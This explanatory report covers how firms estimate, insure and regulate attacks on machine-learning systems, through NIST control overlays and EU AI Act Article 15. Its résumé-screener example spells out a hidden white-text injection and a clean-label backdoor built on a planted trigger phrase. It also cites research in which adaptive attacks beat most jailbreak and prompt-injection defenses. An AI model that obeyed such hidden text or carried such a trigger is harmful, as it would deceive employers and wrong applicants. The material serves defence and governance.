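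*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports experts' estimates of how much AI would increase different parts of a cyber risk. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the harm, than about probabilities. One expert apparently ignored the starting value and gave a figure a third as large. In a FAIR calculation, attempts per year and loss per success are quantities, so the payments company should expect the widest disagreement on those two.

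### What breach-cost data can supply

The best-known figures on losses come from an annual report that the Ponemon Institute researches and IBM sponsors. According to IBM (2026), the latest edition covers breaches at 602 organizations between March 2025 and February 2026, which cost $4.99 million on average. More than 20% of the organizations reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), the most expensive types of these breaches were model inversion, which extracts private training data from a model, at $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists data poisoning among the costliest attacks but gives no amount.

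The payments company shouldn't put $5 million into its FAIR calculation. The most common causes of the AI breaches were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%), so many of the breaches were ordinary intrusions into systems around a model. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) also covers only data breaches, which it defines as events that potentially put confidential records at risk. Poisoning a payment model with false disputes so that it blocks honest customers exposes no records, so it would not count as a breach, however much it cost.

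In the 2025 edition, 13% of the 600 breached organizations reported an incident involving an AI model or application. Of those, 21% (about 16 organizations) reported evasion and 15% (about 12) reported data poisoning. Because every organization in the study had suffered a breach, 12 out of 600 doesn't mean that 2% of companies suffer poisoning in a year. IBM cautions that the sampling wasn't scientific, so margins of error don't apply, and that the sample probably favors organizations with mature security programs.

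Secondhand figures also need checking. Kiteworks, a security vendor, gives averages of $5.33 million for AI-related breaches and $4.70 million for the others in *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026). If 21% of breaches were AI-related, those averages would combine to about $4.83 million, below the overall average of $4.99 million. Reaching $4.99 million would take an AI share of about 46%, so the $5.33 million probably covers a wider group, perhaps including breaches through AI tools that employees used without approval. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) mistakenly gives the overall average as $6 million, which is the average for breaches in which the attackers used AI.

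IBM divides the cost of a data breach into detection, notification, response and lost business, and these categories are more useful than its totals. If an attacker poisoned a payment model, the company would not have to notify people of leaked records, but it would have to investigate, retrain the model and win back merchants. It can estimate each of these costs from its own payroll, fees and past customer losses.

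### What insurers' behavior shows

Insurers make money by pricing uncertain losses, so their willingness to cover attacks on models is a clue to whether anyone can price the losses from those attacks. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the insurer Berkley has introduced a broader exclusion, which it labels "absolute". The law firm Fenwick observes that some insurers are adding explicit AI cover, but that exclusions are more common. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that filings for exclusions were increasing by July 2026, but that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use them when policies came up for renewal.

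The Verisk exclusions are weak evidence that insurers consider AI risk impossible to price. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover harm to other people, while the payments company would mostly lose its own income. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the agents' association Big "I", reproduces their definition of generative AI, which covers systems that can "create content or responses". A model that returns a fraud score arguably falls outside this definition, though an insurer might argue that a score is a response. Jones Day suggests that cyber or property policies may still cover business interruption involving AI.

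Excluding a risk from general policies can also be a step toward pricing it, because the insurer can then sell cover for it separately. Darryl Smith, a lawyer at Clyde & Co, says in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* that the standard forms help insurers define, price and manage AI risks. Insurers may also worry less about any one company's loss than about many claims at once, for example if a backdoor turned up in a model that thousands of customers use. Böhme similarly argues that the market can handle individual cyber losses but that very little is known about systemic ones. By that reasoning, false disputes against one company's own model should be easier to insure than a poisoned public model.

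The payments company can ask an insurer for a quote. Suppose the insurer offers to pay €900,000 after a successful poisoning attack for a premium of €45,000 a year. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, so this one presumably puts the yearly probability of a successful attack below 5%, which is evidence against buying the €30,000 service. But the insurer may know no more than the company does, and the policy may require proof of an attack that the company couldn't provide. A refusal to quote would show that the insurer is uncertain or uninterested, but not that the risk is high.

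### Invented ranges and false precision

A skeptical director might object that the whole exercise turns guesses into a chart that looks like a measurement. Three people guess three ranges, and a computer draws from them 10,000 times. The many draws make the arithmetic more exact but add no information about dishonest merchants. The board may trust a figure of €81,000 more than the word "moderate", although both come from the same guesses. The staff's lowest and highest values allow an average loss anywhere from €1,000 to about €776,000 a year.

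The objection is right about how to present the result. The company should show that range and round the average to "roughly €80,000", and nobody should use the simulation to decide between two risks whose ranges almost coincide. The ranges are still useful because people can challenge them. A director who thinks 0.2 attempts a year is absurd can change the figure and see whether the decision changes. In the *Case Study* published by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, the security team at the Swiss telecom company Swisscom criticized its old heat map, a color-coded risk matrix, because nobody could say what "red" or "high" meant and the person scoring a risk might never have defined that risk. Swisscom adopted FAIR, although people can still define risks poorly when using it.

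The reply works only if the ranges are honest estimates. An analyst who already wants the service can justify it by raising the lower end from 0.1% to 1%, and the simulation won't reveal the change. The company can guard against this by having each expert write down a range before the group discusses it, and by calculating the 6.7% threshold only afterward. If the range still includes that threshold and its average depends on a lower limit that nobody can defend, the calculation hasn't settled the question, and a manager has to decide on other grounds, such as whether the company could survive a €2.3 million loss.

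## Requiring controls directly: NIST's overlays and the EU AI Act

The payments company's decision about its dispute check depended on how often dishonest merchants would attack, which nobody knew. A standard or a law can name the attack and call for controls against it without an estimate of how often it happens. CISOs already find it easier to get money to close a gap against a recognized framework than to reduce a high risk score, so a control against poisoning might get funded just because such a framework lists it.

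NIST is compiling a voluntary list of security controls for AI systems. The European Union names the attacks in law, in Article 15 of its AI Act.

### From attack to control in NIST's outline

NIST's catalog of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, has more than a thousand entries. One of them, AC-06 ("least privilege"), limits each person and program to the access it needs. US federal agencies must choose their controls from the catalog, and many companies use it voluntarily. NIST also publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An overlay adapts the catalog to one kind of system by adding, changing or dropping controls. Overlays already exist for industrial equipment and high-performance computing, according to the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026).

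In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. NIST staff start from the attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which numbers each one (evasion is NISTAML.022 and data poisoning is NISTAML.013). They look for controls in the catalog that counter each attack, mark the ones that a company on the moderate baseline should already have, and add advice on applying them to a model. They also do a "notional" risk assessment, which identifies the attacks that fit a type of use, but they don't have to estimate how often an attack happens to give it a control.

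The outline covers one model that predicts when machines will need maintenance and another that screens job applicants' résumés. NIST worked through eleven controls as examples, and this table lists the eight most relevant to evasion and poisoning. "Model poisoning" here means tampering with the model itself rather than with its training data.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What NIST adds for a model | Attacks NIST links to it |
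|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Give training pipelines their own accounts, limited to specific datasets | Data poisoning, model poisoning |
| CM-02, baseline configuration | Yes | Include data pipelines and model files in the recorded configuration | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
| CM-04, impact analyses | Yes | Check how a planned change affects the model's behavior | Evasion |
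| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Yes | Scan at deployment and after significant changes to the model | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning |
| SI-04(02), automated monitoring | Yes | Detect attempts at poisoning, evasion and extraction | Model extraction |
| SA-11(02), threat modeling | No | Track weaknesses in the model, its data and its tools | Evasion, data poisoning, model poisoning |
| SA-15(01), quality metrics | No | Set benchmarks for resilience to known attacks, and hold back a model that misses them | Evasion |
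| SA-15(08), reuse of threat information | No | Apply lessons from earlier deployments | Evasion |

Five of the eleven controls are already in the moderate baseline, so a company that has implemented it would reuse those five with new advice and add the other six. NIST proposes keeping the wording of all eleven requirements. It sets a new parameter for one, the timing of vulnerability scans, and otherwise adapts the controls by rewriting the discussion that accompanies them. An auditor who checks only the requirements could therefore pass a company that had ignored the new advice.

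Some of the links between attacks and controls are also weak. CM-04 is about planned changes to a system, but an attacker who alters an input doesn't change the system. Automated monitoring is probably the most useful control here against evasion, and NIST's own advice mentions evasion, but the draft links the control only to model theft. Vassilev, who leads the work on the taxonomy, has presented the numbering as a way to help industry build compliance-checking products. A product that looked up evasion (NISTAML.022) in this draft would miss the monitoring control.

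None of the eleven controls is linked to backdoor poisoning or to clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies harmful examples with correct labels. NIST says its list is incomplete and names 48 more controls as candidates. These include checking inputs, restricting inputs to trusted sources, penetration testing, and recording where components and data came from (provenance). They also include automatic voltage controls for power equipment, so the list appears to need pruning. The SP 800-53 catalog contains neither adversarial training nor any method of searching a model for backdoors. NIST has asked whether it should add controls that the catalog lacks.

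The method also assumes that a company already has a working security program and the full moderate baseline in place. A small company that has never used SP 800-53 would first have to do that work before applying the overlay. At the January workshop, NIST asked participants whether the moderate baseline adequately captures the risks of AI systems.

### The state of NIST's drafts

NIST planned to publish a draft of the predictive AI overlay, with a volume explaining the method, by the end of June 2026. On October 20, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the January outline as the latest document. NIST renamed the project that day from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of September 29 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of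 "Artificial Intelligence". The project still covers ordinary classifiers, such as résumé screeners. NIST intended to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it had the resources.

On November 9, NIST published a draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy behind the overlay, with comments open until December 18. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on AI agents and has a new index of attacks on them. If the final edition renumbers older attacks, the overlay's links will need updating.

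The related Cyber AI Profile is less detailed. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that a security program should achieve, to AI. The preliminary draft, NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 for each of three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. This separates attacks on AI from attacks that use AI, which several of the surveys of security chiefs mixed together.

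NIST's draft advises planning specific responses to data poisoning, but puts this advice under using AI for defense. For securing AI systems, the entry for the same outcome is just "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." A company that reads only the column about protecting its own models would miss this advice. The draft usefully warns risk assessors that methods for calculating and ranking AI risks have to differ from those for other software because AI behaves less predictably, but it doesn't give a method there.

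Assigning roles and responsibilities has priority 3 for securing AI systems, although participants in NIST's earlier working sessions had complained that it was unclear who owned AI risk. They also said they strongly needed guidance on assessing risk, and CISOs told NIST that they were very busy and could use help setting priorities.

NIST (2026) proposed revisions for discussion at the first of three online sessions in April and May 2026. As of its May roadmap, NIST (2026) still had to publish an initial public draft, hold a third workshop and publish the final version. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, uses the new name and lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

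### What Article 15 demands

Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. These systems must also resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The main duty to meet these requirements falls on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

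The fifth paragraph of the article requires, where appropriate, technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning), inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes (adversarial examples or model evasion), attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is lower for small companies.

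Likelihood still affects which measures the Act requires. Measures have to suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A provider could argue that poisoning is so improbable for its system that it needs few defenses, but it would have to make that argument in its documentation, and a regulator could challenge it. By contrast, a company can leave the attack out of a risk register without being asked why.

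Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and parts of law enforcement. The payments company's model isn't included, because the entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A face check that only confirms that people are who they claim to be is also exempt. Spam filters and the online shop's review classifier aren't listed. Most of the attacks described so far therefore target systems that Article 15 doesn't cover.

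Other rules may fill some of the gaps. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, including in payments and fraud detection. OCC (2026) has sections on cybersecurity, testing and auditability, and it gives an example of how to sort systems into risk tiers. It applies to banks, so it wouldn't directly cover an independent payments company.

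The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, largely because the supporting standards were late. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to start the duties on December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so an older product could stay outside Article 15 for years.

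### Standards for the missing details

Article 15 doesn't specify how much resistance to attack is enough; European standards are supposed to do that. If a provider follows a standard whose reference the Commission has published for this purpose, regulators presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on cybersecurity for AI systems, prEN 18282.

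ETSI, another European standards body, already has a finished standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. It grew out of a British government code of practice and sets out 13 principles, from secure design to the disposal of old models and data. It divides duties among developers, operators who run the system, and data custodians who control access to data. That division could help the shop decide who should check the clicks. Developers must consider data poisoning when they analyze threats, and must test a model's security before releasing it. But the standard sets no minimum level of resistance to evasion or poisoning, and it wasn't written to create the presumption under the AI Act.

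In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, their guidance on security threats to AI systems. It is meant to help organizations recognize attacks and choose countermeasures. Because it gives advice instead of requirements, a company can't be certified as complying with it the way it can with ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for security management.

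### A résumé screener under both sets of rules

The résumé screener is one of the few examples that fall under both schemes, since NIST chose it for its outline and the AI Act classifies recruitment as high-risk. Suppose an employer buys a screener from a vendor. The model ranks applicants, recruiters read only the highest-ranked résumés, and the vendor regularly retrains the model on the employer's hiring decisions.

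In an evasion attack, an unsuitable applicant could paste the job advertisement into a résumé in white text on a white background. Recruiters would see a normal page, but the model would process the hidden text and rate the résumé a perfect match.

Under NIST's outline, the developer would include this trick in its threat model and set a benchmark for resisting it. The advice is the same for in-house developers and vendors, so an employer using a vendor would need to put the requirement in the contract. Under Article 15, the duty falls directly on the vendor as the provider. The employer must follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works.

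Suppose the vendor takes 1,000 résumés that recruiters have rejected and runs them through the model in several versions.

| Version of the rejected résumés | Ranked high enough to be read |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50 |
| With the advertisement hidden in white text | 430 |
| The same, after the vendor makes the model ignore text a person can't see | 50 |
| With the advertisement's phrases written visibly into the job history | 380 |

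An auditor could accept the first three rows as evidence because they list an attack, a control and a measured improvement from a repeatable test. Only the fourth row shows that applicants can still fool the model by making the same words visible. Neither NIST's outline nor Article 15 specifies which attacks the vendor has to test, so the vendor could omit that row and still have a credible report. It is also hard to say when visible wording becomes an attack, because applicants routinely adapt their résumés to an advertisement.

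Poisoning is more difficult. A staffing agency could add an unusual phrase, such as "steady hands, clear plans", to the résumés of its best candidates for a year. The employer hires many of them, and after retraining the model treats the phrase as a sign of success. The agency then adds the phrase to the résumés of weak candidates. This is a clean-label backdoor, because the good candidates were in fact hired and the labels are therefore correct.

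Least privilege wouldn't stop the agency, which only sends in résumés and never touches the training database. The employer could show an auditor perfect access records without having reduced this risk. The threat model is more useful, but only if it includes agencies as possible attackers. A provenance record, still only a candidate for NIST's overlay, would show which résumés came from which agency. It wouldn't reveal the backdoor by itself, but staff could use it to search for phrases that predict hiring only in résumés from one source.

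Under the AI Act, the vendor has to document where its training data came from and its measures against poisoning, and include dated and signed test reports in the technical documentation. For recruitment systems, the vendor carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body, so an independent expert may see the file only if a regulator asks for it. If the employer retrains the model in a way that the vendor hadn't planned for, and the change is substantial, the law treats the employer as the provider, and it takes on these duties too.

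US assessors who work from SP 800-53 examine documents, interview staff and test whether a control operates. For the agency's attack, the best evidence would be a blind exercise like the one suggested for the payments company, in which the vendor's staff try to find a phrase planted in a copy of the hiring data. Neither scheme clearly requires that exercise.

### Whether the required defenses work

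When NIST released the January 2024 edition of its taxonomy, it warned that there was no foolproof way to protect AI systems, SecurityWeek reported. The evidence since then is stronger for some defenses than for others.

Adversarial training has the most thorough measurements. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) tested it on a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary models classify almost all of these photographs correctly. Their best adversarially trained model classified 74% correctly when a strong automated attack could change each pixel slightly, 3 percentage points above the previous record. From the trend across models of different sizes, the researchers predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, partly because some altered images no longer clearly showed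 the original object even to people.

The defense helps, but a model that gets a quarter of altered images wrong shouldn't control a door on its own. The result also covers only tiny changes in pixels, not attacks with printed eyeglass frames. Adversarial training on images doesn't help a company that screens résumés.

Input checks can stop a known trick, but CERT/CC warned in 2020 that they fail against an attacker who knows about them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They designed attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including filters, using knowledge of each defense. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

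A good score in robustness testing may therefore be a poor guide to how a defense will perform against real attackers. The auditor's most useful question is whether the testers knew how the defense worked and had time to get around it. Passing a fixed set of old attacks shows only that the vendor has blocked those attacks. Testing by people who know the defense costs more, because a skilled person has to design new attacks each time the defense changes. Without it, a defense could satisfy the "quality metrics" in NIST's outline and still fail within a week.

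Filtering the data is an unreliable defense against poisoning, since Draganov and colleagues' filters missed nearly all of the poisoned answers the team had made. Limiting how much any source can affect the model gives a firmer guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a version of this that splits the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A poisoned example can then affect only the model trained on its group.

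The employer's vendor could put all of an agency's candidates into the same group. With 25 models, the agency could then corrupt at most one vote. A weak candidate whom the models reject by 15 votes to 10 would still lose by 14 to 11, although one rejected by 13 to 12 could get through. The guarantee holds whatever the agency writes, as long as it can't pose as several agencies. However, the method reduces accuracy, because each model trains on only a twenty-fifth of the data. In Levine and Feizi's experiments on handwritten digits, the method guaranteed the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On the small photographs that Bartoldson's team used, it could do so against only nine.

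Either this method or a one-page policy about trusted data would satisfy a requirement to "address data poisoning." Article 15 leaves the choice to the provider, which is sensible while the research is still changing, but a provider under commercial pressure will be tempted to choose the policy because it is cheaper.

### The objection that controls become paperwork

Critics of required controls argue that companies do what auditors can check, and that documents are the easiest thing to check. Companies could meet several of the additions in NIST's outline largely by writing documents, such as a threat model, a set of metrics or a note about lessons learned. The employer in the example could have all three, and the agency's phrase could still work.

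A uniform requirement can also waste money. If the organization that trains its model only on its own clinical studies had to spend as much on poisoning controls as the online shop, most of that spending would be wasted. Neither scheme requires identical spending, since NIST intends companies to tailor its overlays as needed and Article 15 lets requirements vary with circumstances. But a company can tailor controls sensibly only if it has assessed who can reach its data, so a list of required controls doesn't remove the need for that assessment.

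But NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* points out that many organizations already implement controls from the SP 800-53 catalog and have processes for planning and assessing them. A new control can use the same budget cycle and assessors. At the online shop, the check on new accounts' clicks might be put off indefinitely for lack of a convincing likelihood estimate, but if it were a listed control, the next audit would show that it had no owner.

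This reply is convincing about how to get a control adopted, but less so about whether the control will work. A scanner can confirm that a server has its patch but not that a model resists evasion, and assessors may not know enough about models to judge the vendor's test.

A company can avoid part of this problem by requiring specific results. The employer's contract could replace "the vendor shall address evasion" with a requirement that a tester who knows the vendor's defenses get no more than 100 of 1,000 rejected résumés past the screener, and that the vendor repeat the test after each retraining. The vendor in the example would fail this test because of the visible phrases. The employer could then also have recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked résumés, which would limit the damage without improving the model.
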